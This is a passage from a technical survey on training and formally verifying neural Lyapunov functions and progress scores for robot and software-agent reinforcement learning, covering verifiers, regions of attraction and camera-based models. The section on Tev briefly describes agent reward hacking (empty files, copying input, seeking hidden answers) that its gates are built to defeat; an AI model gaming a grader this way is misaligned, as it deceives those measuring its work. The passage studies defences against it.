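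The rewards used in practice need stronger assumptions. They level off when V is large and include a penalty for control effort, which makes the discount factor matter again. By their formula, when λ = 0.1 and the state is close to the goal, the known controller's effort penalty can be up to about 0.9 times the cost from V for γ = 0.9 and 9.9 times for γ = 0.99.

The theorem covers only a region around the goal, and it applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Olkin and colleagues show that a policy whose actions stay close to the optimal ones will still approach the goal, but may stop a small distance away.

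Olkin and colleagues checked the bounds numerically on a mass moving along a line and on a cart with a pole. They also trained a policy for the mass with reinforcement learning, and its behaviour stayed within the theoretical bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. In their humanoid experiment, the robot converged to a steady walk from standing still, but the theorem does not cover this case because the robot's speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground and its goal is a repeating motion instead of a single state. They leave a proof for that case to future work.

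## How neural Lyapunov functions are trained and proved

In most of the work above, a designer supplied the Lyapunov function. When nobody can write one down, engineers can train a neural network as V and then run a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that V meets the conditions at every state in a region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add that state to the training data and train again. They repeat this until the verifier has covered the whole region without finding a counterexample.

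### What the engineer supplies

The verifier compares V before and after each step, so it needs the policy, which picks the action, and equations of motion that give the next state for every state and action. The policies tested in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) are networks trained beforehand. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train the policy together with V.

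The engineer also has to specify a goal state, at which the system stays at rest under the policy, and a bounded region around that state. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. For a simulated two-joint robot arm, Yarbrough and colleagues used a box in which each joint is within 22.5 degrees of its goal angle and turns at up to 22.5 degrees per second. The proof does not cover states outside those limits.

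### Penalising violations

Training starts from a sample of states x₁ to x_N in the region. With the goal at 0, Yarbrough and colleagues minimise

V(0)² + average of φ(−V(x_i)) + 1.5 × average of φ(V̇(x_i)),

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and φ(z) = log(1 + e^(8z))/8. The three terms penalise a V that is not zero at the goal, not positive elsewhere, or not falling. A state where V rises at a rate of 0.5 adds about 0.50 to the last average before weighting, while one where V falls at that rate adds only 0.002. If V holds level, the state still adds 0.09, which pushes the network to leave some margin.

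Yarbrough and colleagues adapted this loss from Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), an early system that combined a loss on sampled states with a verifier that returned counterexamples.

Some networks meet part of the requirements whatever their weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli get their best pendulum results with V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that can stretch or shrink distances only within set limits. With their usual limits of 0.5 and 2, V lies between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance to the goal. V is therefore zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so only the decrease condition has to be trained for and proved.

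Training V and the policy together from random weights often fails, because a random policy may send the system away from the goal, and then no V can fall. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller, then train V for that policy, and then adjust both. Every ten passes, they also search for violations by starting from random states and moving in the direction that most increases V(next) − V(current). This search takes much less computation than a proof and removes most faults before the verifier runs. On the pendulum, the structured network passed the verifier in the first round in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

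### A proof by hand

Consider a system with one state variable x, whose next state is

x′ = 0.5x + 0.2x².

The goal is 0 and the candidate is V(x) = |x|. For positive x, the decrease condition requires 0.5x + 0.2x² − x to be negative.

Because a verifier can't try every number between 1 and 2, it bounds V(x′) − V(x) over the whole interval at once. In this interval, x′ is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 2² = 1.8 and V(x) is at least 1, so V(x′) − V(x) is at most 0.8. This positive bound doesn't show whether V decreases throughout the interval, because it combines the largest x′ with the smallest x, and no single state has both. The verifier therefore halves the interval and computes a bound for each half.

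| Interval | Upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +0.800 | Split |
| 1 to 1.5 | +0.200 | Split |
| 1.5 to 2 | +0.300 | Split |
| 1 to 1.25 | −0.063 | Proved |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | −0.050 | Proved |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | −0.013 | Proved |
| 1.75 to 2 | +0.050 | Split |
| 1.75 to 1.875 | −0.109 | Proved |
| 1.875 to 2 | −0.075 | Proved |

Five short intervals that pass the check now cover everything from 1 to 2, so V falls at every state there, including untested ones. On the other side of the goal, the interval from −2 to −1 passes without being split.

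From 2 to 4, the bound is +3.2, which is again inconclusive. But verifiers also test individual states, and at the midpoint, x = 3, the next state is 3.3. V rises there, so x = 3 is a counterexample.

Retraining V would not remove it. Starting from 3, the system goes to 3.3, 3.8 and 4.8 and never returns, so no function could meet all the conditions along that path. The engineer has to shrink the region or change the policy. Retraining helps in other cases, where the system reaches the goal and V is at fault.

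The exact limit is 2.5, where x′ equals x. With this method, an interval that ends at u passes if it is shorter than 0.5u − 0.2u². That limit is 0.2 at u = 2, but only 0.048 at 2.4 and about 0.005 at 2.49. Splitting works for any interval strictly between 0 and 2.5, but it takes more pieces as the interval gets closer to either end.

### How verifiers search a region

A verifier is *sound* if the condition holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the condition or finds a true counterexample. A sound verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault.

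Some verifiers are *SMT solvers* (for satisfiability modulo theories), which search for values that make a logical formula true. The engineer has the solver search the region for a state at which V does not decrease. If the solver shows that none exists, the condition is proved. The solver dReal handles sines, exponentials and other functions common in equations of motion, but it works to a numerical tolerance, so it may report a violation at a state where the condition narrowly holds.

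Mixed-integer programs suit networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The program gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Once these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function. Twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations, but solvers can usually rule out most of them in groups. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and compute an upper bound on V(next) − V(current) in each one. A negative bound proves that V decreases from every state in the cell. Because they replace the nonlinear equations of motion with linear bounds, a positive bound may come from the approximation rather than a real violation.

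The third family uses *bound propagation*, which replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it, then combines these lines through the whole calculation. For example, if a ReLU unit's input lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75 × (input + 1). This bound is 0.75 too high when the input is 0, but splitting the range at 0 removes the error.

Lines give tighter bounds than intervals because they keep track of the fact that x′ and V(x) depend on the same x. Between 1 and 2, x² is never above the line 3x − 2. So

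V(x′) − V(x) = 0.2x² − 0.5x ≤ 0.2(3x − 2) − 0.5x = 0.1x − 0.4,

which is at most −0.2. One step replaces the nine rows of the table.

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) used it to verify learned policies and Lyapunov functions, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual steps. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it computes a bound over the whole box in one pass. If that bound is inconclusive, it splits the box and bounds each part, which is called *branch-and-bound*. It can split the longest side or the side that affects the bound most, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

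α,β-CROWN can be much faster than dReal. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, used both tools to verify the same Lyapunov function for a two-state model of electrical generators. dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, while α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on one graphics processor. On a second two-state system, dReal took 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53.

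### Close to the goal

V is zero at the goal and cannot fall further, so its decrease shrinks to zero as the system approaches the goal. In the worked example, the bound on any interval from 0 to u is 0.5u + 0.2u², which is positive however small u is, so the verifier cannot prove that V falls there. It can prove the range from 0.5 to 1 with two intervals, the range from 0.25 to 0.5 with two more, and so on. Twenty intervals cover the range from 1 down to about 0.001, but no finite number reaches 0.

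Most verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within 10⁻⁶ of the goal in every variable. They report exclusions of about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻² for LyZNet, which both use dReal, and about 0.1, on a rescaled measure, for a 2025 method that uses α,β-CROWN.

The proof then shows that the system gets close to the goal, but not that it settles exactly there, since it might circle inside the excluded neighbourhood forever. For a drawer that counts as open at 98%, this hardly matters, provided the neighbourhood lies within the set of finished states and the system can't leave it.

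Liu removes the gap by building V from a simple function V_p, which he calls the anchor, that is already proved to work close to the goal. He multiplies V_p by e^(N(x) − N(0)), where N is an ordinary neural network. The multiplier is 1 at the goal, so V is close to V_p nearby. Liu proves that every V built this way meets the Lyapunov conditions in some neighbourhood of the goal, whatever the network's weights.

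He then works with the rate of decrease relative to V, because this rate does not vanish at the goal. The same idea works on the hand example, where dividing V(x′) by V(x) gives |0.5 + 0.2x|. This ratio lies between 0.02 and 0.98 for every x from −2.4 to 2.4 other than 0. Since it is below 1, a single interval is enough to prove the decrease on both sides of the goal and right up to it.

Liu uses a calculated bound for the states nearest the goal and the verifier for the rest. To use this method, the engineer must first show that the motion near the goal resembles a simpler system with a known Lyapunov function.

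### Reading off the region of attraction

A proof that V falls at every state in a box does not show that every state in the box leads to the goal. At x = −7 in the worked example, the next state is 6.3, so V falls from 7 to 6.3, as the condition requires. But from 6.3 the system moves to 11.1 and cannot return.

The remedy is to use a *level set*, which contains all the states where V is below some number c, much as a minimum progress score defines a region. If V falls throughout the level set, and no step from inside it lands outside the box, a system that starts in the level set never leaves it and must reach the goal. In the worked example, c can be as high as 2.5, which certifies the states between −2.5 and 2.5.

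The true region of attraction runs from −5 to 2.5. From x = −4, for instance, the system goes to 1.2 and then on to the goal. The level set leaves out states like this because |x| has the same value at x and −x. A better-shaped V could include more of them.

Li and colleagues' tutorial turns this into a condition a verifier can check over a box. For every state in the box, either V is at least c, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. With c = 2.4, the counterexample at x = 3 satisfies the condition, because V is 3 there. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would reject many functions that work on a smaller level set.

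Ledesma Martin and Pauli find c by computing the lowest value of V among the states just outside the proved region that the system could reach in one step. Any c below that value is safe. They then try to extend the proof outwards, one ring at a time, without retraining. On the pendulum, the certified area averaged 821 for their structured network after this expansion, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic formula. On a vehicle-steering task, the certified area was 56 for the quadratic formula but only 24 for the network, so a more flexible V does not always give a larger region.

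Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, aim for the largest possible region from the start. They define V as the sum of a cost over all future steps, where the cost is infinite if the system breaks a safety limit. V is then finite exactly at the states from which the system reaches the goal safely. They train a network to approximate W = 1 − e^(−V), which runs from 0 at the goal to 1 at states from which the system fails.

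Φ = 1 − W = e^(−V) would make a natural progress score. Each step multiplies Φ by e^cost, so a step with a cost of 0.05 raises Φ from 0.60 to 0.63. Φ is exactly 0 in states from which the policy cannot finish safely. A trained network only approximates this function, so Serry and colleagues still need a verifier to certify a region.

### Disturbances and chance

A proof is only as reliable as the equations it is based on. If the coefficient 0.2 in the worked example were really 0.3, the state x = 2 would move to 2.2, so V would not fall there as proved.

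Engineers can allow for such errors by proving the condition for every disturbance up to a stated size. Suppose each step removes at least 10% of V, but a disturbance can add up to 0.02. Then V(next) ≤ 0.9V + 0.02, which guarantees that V falls towards 0.2 if it starts higher, but doesn't guarantee that it falls any further. The system ends up near the goal and stays there, provided the proved level set extends at least to V = 0.2.

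In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks that limit how quickly the Lyapunov function V can change. This limit lets the verifier calculate how far V can curve between the states it has evaluated. For a pendulum under a varying outside torque, they certified 72% of the state region with their smallest network, compared with 29% for Chang, Roohi and Gao's method.

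A worst-case bound can be too strict when large disturbances are possible but rare. Engineers can instead prove that V falls on average, which is the version of the decrease condition described earlier.

Such a proof usually gives a probability of success instead of a certainty. Suppose a verifier has proved the average decrease only where V is below 10, and the system starts with V = 1. Let p be the probability that V ever reaches 10. If the run ends when that happens, the average of V is then at least 10p. V never rises on average before then, so its average can't exceed the starting value of 1, and p is at most 0.1. The system therefore has at least a 90% chance of staying in the proved region, where it keeps approaching the goal.

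*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies this approach to neural networks, with dReal as the verifier. The network certified a larger region than a polynomial Lyapunov function did, but generating training data and verifying the result require much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

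A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Yarbrough and colleagues' verifier, Hyperlyve, lists all these regions and checks them separately. It starts in one region and crosses each side into the neighbouring regions, until none are left. Many processors can share the work, because the regions that a later layer creates inside one region do not depend on those inside another.

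V is linear within a region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and testing the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. Its slope is also constant, so the verifier only has to bound the equations of motion. A verifier that takes the whole box at once has to bound V and the motion together, and the errors in the two bounds compound.

In one example, a network with eight units in a single hidden layer divides a square into sixteen regions. The system reaches its goal from every starting state, but the network violates a condition in ten of the regions. Hyperlyve returns a counterexample for each of these regions, so the next round of training can correct all ten violations.

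This also helps with rare faults. Early in training on a three-state system, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and a third verifier, Vibecheck, each found a first counterexample in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve found 220 more in the next nine. Late in training on the two-joint arm, when only one region still contained a fault, Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck had not found it after an hour. A single small faulty region in a progress score would be similarly hard to find, and random tests could easily miss it.

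Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from one aircraft collision avoidance network with 39,835 regions, which took Hyperlyve 8 seconds and the two competitors 350 and 1,212 seconds. On several small networks, a competitor was faster. On the largest network, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in 16 minutes, and neither competitor finished within an hour. Neither the collision avoidance network nor the largest network was a Lyapunov function.

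They also prove that verification is *co-NP-complete*, both for showing that V is positive and for showing that it falls. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but showing that none exists is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Unless P equals NP, no method can avoid very long run times in the worst case. In theory, Hyperlyve is sound and, given unlimited time, complete. In practice, the small neighbourhood of the goal remains unproved.

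### How large the proofs are

The table shows some of the larger and slower proofs from 2026 and two typical small ones. The times are not directly comparable because the computers differed and some times include training.

| System | State variables | Network for V | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 2 | 2 layers of 32 units, plus the anchor | 20 s | Proof |
| Pendulum | 2 | 342 parameters | 4 min | Training, proof and expansion |
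| Two-joint arm | 4 | 3 layers of 14 units | 53 min | Training and proof |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1 hidden layer | 8 min | Proof of decrease |
| Industrial robot arm | 8 | 1 hidden layer | 9.5 h | Proof of decrease |
| Spread of an epidemic | 10 | 3 layers of 8 units | 77 s | Training and proof |

The ten-state epidemic model from Yarbrough and colleagues has the most state variables, yet it took far less time than their four-state arm. Its network had 107 regions, compared with 3,010 for the arm, and its equations are simpler. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend only on the number of state variables. Hyperlyve completed the proof for the finished ten-state function in about three seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both timed out after an hour.

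For similar systems, however, each extra variable can add a lot of computing time. Cutting each side of a box into ten parts gives 100 smaller boxes with two variables and ten billion with ten. On the same graphics processor, Wei and colleagues' proof of decrease took 0.7 seconds for a two-state pendulum and 9.5 hours for the eight-state arm in the table. dReal had not finished on the arm after 12 hours. For one of Wei and colleagues' bounding methods, doubling the required precision doubles the worst-case number of boxes with two variables and multiplies it by 16 with eight. Deeper networks also take longer to verify. For a cart with a pole, going from two layers to four raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds.

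For his largest example, which also has ten state variables, Liu relied on testing instead of proof. He checked about a million random states, half of which lay in the proposed region of attraction, and found no violations. He calls this numerical evidence and says that proofs for such systems remain difficult for both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

Work that gives up either the neural network or the proof has handled more state variables. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) handles up to 2,000 by finding a non-neural function for each small subsystem and combining these functions. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of subsystems, but the method requires their influence on one another to be limited, which would be hard to ensure for a gripper and the drawer it is pulling. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural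 Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also exploits such structure, but with neural functions.

*SCORE* (2026) covers a linear system with 500 state variables, but its guarantee is statistical. In the same test, methods that combined neural networks with SMT solvers failed beyond two variables. This is not a general limit for neural Lyapunov functions, because Yarbrough and colleagues have proved them for ten variables.

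### When the policy changes

During reinforcement learning, an engineer would have to prove again that V falls each time the policy is updated. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to prove that V was correct for the two-joint arm, even when it started with a correct V. Repeating that after each of 1,000 updates would take about 40 hours, and many of the proofs would fail because an early policy does not reach the goal.

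The control Lyapunov condition avoids this problem because it requires only that, at each state, some action lowers V. It is therefore enough to prove that one policy's actions lower V. An engineer could verify V once with a slow but dependable controller, then keep using V while a faster policy learns. The proof would rule out false peaks in the corresponding progress score, but it would not show that the new policy finishes the task.

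A verifier can sometimes prove the condition without a policy. Li and colleagues describe a method for a related safety condition that applies when the motors' effect on the motion is proportional to their commands. The best command then always sets each motor to its minimum or maximum, so the verifier only has to check those combinations. There are four for two motors and 128 for a seven-motor arm. The same argument works for the rate at which V falls.

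## What stops the same proof for a camera-based progress model

The proofs in the previous section concern functions of a few numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, but a progress model for the drawer task takes in camera images and a sentence. To prove that its score rises when it should, a verifier would need equations for how the scene changes, a description of the images that can occur, a definition of the finished task, a policy that stays the same, and a network small enough to bound. Faster computers would help with the last two. The first three are mostly specification problems, because someone has to write down what the verifier should prove.

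### Gaps that more computing could close

The Lyapunov networks verified so far are tiny. For example, the pendulum function in the earlier table has 342 parameters. Some related proofs cover networks that read images. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) verified controllers whose layer sizes imply about 37,000 weights each, along with a network of about 31,000 weights that stands in for the camera.

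Progress estimators built on vision-language models typically have billions of weights. One with four billion would be about 59,000 times the size of those two networks together. If the verifier's running time grew only in proportion to size, a run that now takes 800 seconds would take about a year and a half. That estimate is optimistic, because bounds usually get looser as a network gets deeper, so the verifier would also have to split the region into many more pieces.

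The changing policy is a smaller obstacle. As with the smaller networks, an engineer could prove the control Lyapunov condition once and then train any policy against the same score. Here, the proof could use a scripted controller that reads the simulator's state directly.

### Gaps in the specification

A pendulum's equations of motion fit on one line. The drawer is harder to model because the force on the handle is zero until the fingers touch it and then rises abruptly, and because whether the grip holds depends on friction that nobody has measured. A physics simulator has equations for all this, so an engineer could in principle prove something about the simulated drawer. The proof would apply to the real drawer only if the engineer could also bound the difference between the two. The earlier method for small disturbances doesn't help much here, because slightly lower friction can turn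 a successful pull into a slip.

Images are harder still. A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels is a list of 9,216 numbers between 0 and 1. A verifier could search all such lists, but nearly all of them look like static, and a false high score on static matters little if no camera will ever produce it. The usual alternative is to let each pixel of a real image vary slightly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a small change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to cover that change would also admit a huge number of impossible images. The verifier needs the set of images that a camera could take of the drawer, in any lighting and with any clutter, and no formula exists for that set.

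Defining "done" is another obstacle. In a simulator, an engineer can define success as the middle drawer being at least 98% open. Wan and colleagues explain that such tests are mostly confined to simulation because they need the exact positions of objects, which a physics engine provides but a camera system can only estimate. The test can also be wrong, since a robot that pulls the drawer off its rails may pass it. For an instruction such as "fold the cloth neatly", it is not obvious what formula would define success.

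Ruling out different faults requires different items on this list. Proving that Φ rises along good behaviour requires equations of motion. Proving that Φ stays below 0.95 in every unfinished state requires neither equations of motion nor a policy, because the condition concerns one state at a time. But it does require a definition of "unfinished" and a description of every image that an unfinished state can produce. The wrong-drawer fault is mainly a problem of specification, because more computing won't expose the error if the definition of success doesn't specify which drawer should be open.

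### Proofs through a model of the camera

One way to describe the images is to build a function that turns a state into an image. The verifier can then pass a state through this function and the resulting image through the progress model, which makes the progress score a function of the state. Work from 2025 on visual controllers uses this idea to prove that a system stays safe or reaches a target within a fixed number of steps. None of that work proves a decrease condition for a progress score, but the calculation would be similar.

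Geng and colleagues train a network to generate, from the state, the 96-by-96 greyscale camera images that the controllers read. The verifier starts with a small box of states and computes bounds on every pixel, then on the controller's action, and then on the next state. It repeats this for 20 steps. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again. The table shows how much of each starting region the verifier could not classify as meeting or violating the requirement.

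| System | Quantities that vary at the start | Time limit | Share left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 4.3% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 800 s | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 55.6% |

These runs are short. For the pole on a cart, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds. On average, the image and controller networks accounted for 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest.

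The width of the verified bounds depends heavily on the image model. Earlier work used generators that take random numbers as well as the state to produce varied images, so the verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers. On the same starting boxes, such a generator gave bounds on the outcome 1.9 to 69 times as wide as the deterministic model did. The deterministic model avoids this by drawing one image per state, but it leaves out changes in lighting or background.

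These proofs hold for the drawn images, and Geng and colleagues state that the proofs do not cover the real system. In their experiments, the simulated paths with drawn images differed over 20 steps from those with real camera images by less than 1% of the state range in three systems, and by 4.5% for the braking car.

The image model's training poses a further danger for a progress score. It gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action and penalises generated images that lead to a different action, which is sensible when the aim is to predict what the controller will do. An engineer verifying Φ would presumably give more weight to the pixels that affect Φ. Even then, if the training images never show the forearm in front of the handle, the model won't draw it there, and the verifier will report no reversal.

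Estornell and colleagues build the image from separate parts, such as the cart and the pole, instead of using a learned image model. They calculate how each part moves and turns on the screen as the state changes. They then layer the parts into the full image and compute limits on each pixel that hold for every state in the box. Nearer parts cover those behind them, so the method could represent a forearm hiding a handle.

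They tested the method on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Computing the pixel bounds at that size took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 for the two-link arm. The bounds got looser over more steps and generally with larger images. The method also requires known equations of motion and a scene that separates into parts with simple movements. A drawer front sliding outwards might qualify if the engineer could also account for perspective and shadows, but a crumpled cloth would not.

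Both methods leave out the variety of real scenes. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the random inputs to an image generator, which represent things such as lighting and road texture. It proves safety for every value of those inputs, but only from a sample of starting states. Its tests covered aircraft taxiing and lane following, in simulators and with a small physical car.

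Ma and colleagues reduced the images to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels to keep the proofs manageable. The drawer handle might not be visible at that size. The guarantee also assumes that, for every real image, the generator can produce one within a fixed distance of it. They treat this as a matter of enough training data and a flexible enough generator, and do not prove it. For the physical car, they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled images.

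### Separating the proof from the perception

Another approach leaves the image network out of the proof and assumes a limit on its errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a *perception contract*, which gives a set of allowed outputs for each true state. The network's output must always fall in that set, and the controller must keep the system safe for every output in it. Engineers can prove the second condition with standard methods because it doesn't involve images, but they check the first on data.

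A contract for a progress model might require Φ to always be within 0.05 of true progress. If it is, any step that raises true progress by more than 0.1 must also raise Φ, and a state with true progress below 0.90 can't score 0.95. These conclusions require no analysis of the network. Φ might not rise on smaller steps, though, and nearly every step is smaller for a robot that acts 30 times a second. The engineer would have to check progress over a second or more instead.

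A contract is useful only if the network's errors stay within it. Miao and colleagues used contracts learned from data to correct the vision system of a simulated car in 45 situations where it had broken a safety requirement. The correction restored safety in 33 of them. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the real perception errors violated the contracts. For a progress model, the wrong-drawer error would violate the contract by about 0.95, and data without any wrong-drawer attempts would not reveal the violation.

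### Certificates in a latent space

An engineer can use a network called an encoder to compress each observation into a *latent state*, a short list of perhaps ten numbers instead of ten thousand. A second network predicts how the latent state changes after an action, so the engineer doesn't have to model images in full. They can then look for a Lyapunov function W of the latent state.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which such a proof carries over to the original system. The main one is *approximate conjugacy*, which means that encoding the result of the robot's action gives nearly the same latent state as encoding first and then predicting the action's effect. The paper turns this condition into a training loss, so the networks can be trained to satisfy it more closely.

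The prediction error acts like the bounded disturbance in the previous section, so the proof guarantees only that the real system ends up near the goal. A larger error leaves a larger region around the goal where the proof gives no information.

The error bound has to hold at every state in the region, and a low average error on test data does not establish that. Proving the bound for an encoder that reads camera images would again require a description of the possible images. Wan and colleagues describe one system that instead estimates the error statistically from held-out data, so the result holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

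The encoder can also discard information that the task depends on. If it gives the same latent state to an open upper drawer and an open middle drawer, W is zero for both. The robot can then reach the latent goal with the wrong drawer open, even if the latent proof is correct. The paper therefore limits its guarantees to what the geometry of the latent space allows.

### Tev: a progress score with a known answer

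All these difficulties shrink when a program can read the state exactly. In Tev, the clearest example, Hu and colleagues compute Φ for software agents from a hidden correct answer. Their collection has 1,170 tasks in seven areas, including data engineering, security and quantum computing.

In one task, the agent receives six months of messy retail data and has to build a clean database. A program generates the correct customers, products and transactions, writes them to ordinary files, and then damages the files, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. It keeps the original data and a record of every change, so it can determine the correct result without asking a language model or a person to solve the task.

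The potential Φ is built from *nodes*, each a part of the output that a program can check. For the retail task, they include readable files, the table structure, the facts table, the relations between tables, and the totals. Each node v has a weight w_v and a partial score between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The formula is

Φ(s) = sum over all nodes of w_v × (the lowest partial score among v and everything it depends on).

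Suppose the totals depend on the facts table. If the totals are perfect but the facts table scores 0.6, the totals also score 0.6. If the facts table scores 0, even correct totals score 0. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a plausible final report without doing the underlying work.

This formula guarantees part of what a Lyapunov proof would establish. All the weights are positive, so Φ can equal 1 only if every node scores 1. A minimum or a positively weighted sum can fall only if one of its inputs falls, so Φ can fall only if some node's score falls. Both facts hold at every state, so no verifier has to search for exceptions.

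But Φ does not rise at every useful step. Reading a file doesn't change the output, and improving the totals doesn't raise Φ while the facts table is the weaker of the two. In trial runs on the retail task, attempts ended on plateaus at 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1. A condition that requires a rise within several steps therefore suits this score better than the ordinary condition, which requires a rise at every step. It is also easier to satisfy here than on a robot. As long as the input files are intact, the agent can in principle replace a faulty output with a correct one in a single command, so it need not get stuck at a false peak.

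### The gates

Hu and colleagues can't use the formula to show that the node checkers are correct, so they accept a task only if it passes eight automatic tests, which they call gates. Three of these gates support the properties they want Φ to have.

Φ must be *anchored*, meaning it is 0 for the untouched files and 1 exactly when a separate pass-or-fail checker accepts the output. The gate tries 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or looking for the hidden answer, and each must score 0. Φ must be *monotone*, rising to 1 along a reference solution and falling when someone destroys completed work. It must also be *independent*, meaning the progress scorer, the checker and two reference solvers must not share any code, so a bug in one should not automatically appear in the others.

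The other gates check for more specific errors. One damages the part of a finished output that a component of the score should measure, and confirms that the component falls. Another runs the two separately written solvers and rejects the task if their outputs differ, since a difference suggests that the instructions are ambiguous. A third rewrites a correct output in ways that should not affect the grade, and checks that plausible but outdated outputs fail. The remaining two require that the hidden answer stay out of the agent's files and that different random seeds give different tasks.

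These tests cover only chosen states, so an agent might find a way to cheat beyond the fourteen tested. They are still much stricter than the usual checks on a learned score, but they are possible only because the correct answer exists before the task is created. A camera-based model has no such answer to compare with, except in a simulator.

### A reward that gives up policy invariance

Hu and colleagues also depart from potential-based shaping. The reward for an attempt is 0.25 times the final value of Φ, plus 1 if the attempt passes. They do not set the potential to zero at the end, because all failed attempts would then receive the same reward, and their training method learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal rewards.

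A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so every success earns more than any failure. But a less successful policy can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.1. The first earns 0.125 + 0.2025 = 0.33 on average, and the second 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

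On a small set of test tasks, agents trained this way scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.25 for agents rewarded only for passing. Agents rewarded with Φ itself at every turn also averaged 0.29, but more of their attempts ran out of space before submitting, as one would expect from a reward for staying in high-scoring states. That version also gave earlier actions no credit for later progress, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding the level of Φ.

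### Progress functions written by a language model

Writing a progress function by hand for every robot task would be slow. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write them for simulated robots. Given a description of the task and the state variables, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks, then writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another that computes Φ. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, the resulting policies succeeded nearly every time, while the other methods tested succeeded less than 15% of the time.

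Such a program removes several obstacles to a proof because it is short, reads positions instead of images, and defines progress explicitly. A verifier could search it for jumps between subtasks or for unfinished states with high scores, if someone supplied a correct definition of success to compare it with. Any proof that Φ rises would still lack the equations for contact.

Of the two coded approaches, the robot method uses potential-based shaping alongside the simulator's own success signal, so a badly written Φ should slow learning without changing the best policy. Tev's reward lacks that protection, so its gates matter more. Other systems have neither safeguard. Wan and colleagues describe a robot monitor whose developers test whether the generated code runs, but not whether it checks what the task requires.

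### What a clean sample proves

When an engineer can't prove that a condition always holds, they can still test it on many cases and estimate how common violations could be. If a fraction p of cases violate the condition, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. So after 3,000 samples without a violation, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%.

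This calculation requires no equations of motion and works for a network of any size. It also needs no description of realistic images, because the engineer can sample real ones. But someone still has to recognise a violation, which requires knowing the true progress or at least whether the task is done.

The samples must also be independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from 30 videos may carry little more information than 30 samples. The bound is 9.5% with 30 clean samples, compared with 0.1% with 3,000.

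Ma and colleagues use a more general formula that also works when some samples fail. It subtracts a margin from the share of sampled starting states that the verifier proved safe. With their 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so if every sample passed, the formula would guarantee safety from about 97% of starting states. The simpler calculation above would give about 99.85%.

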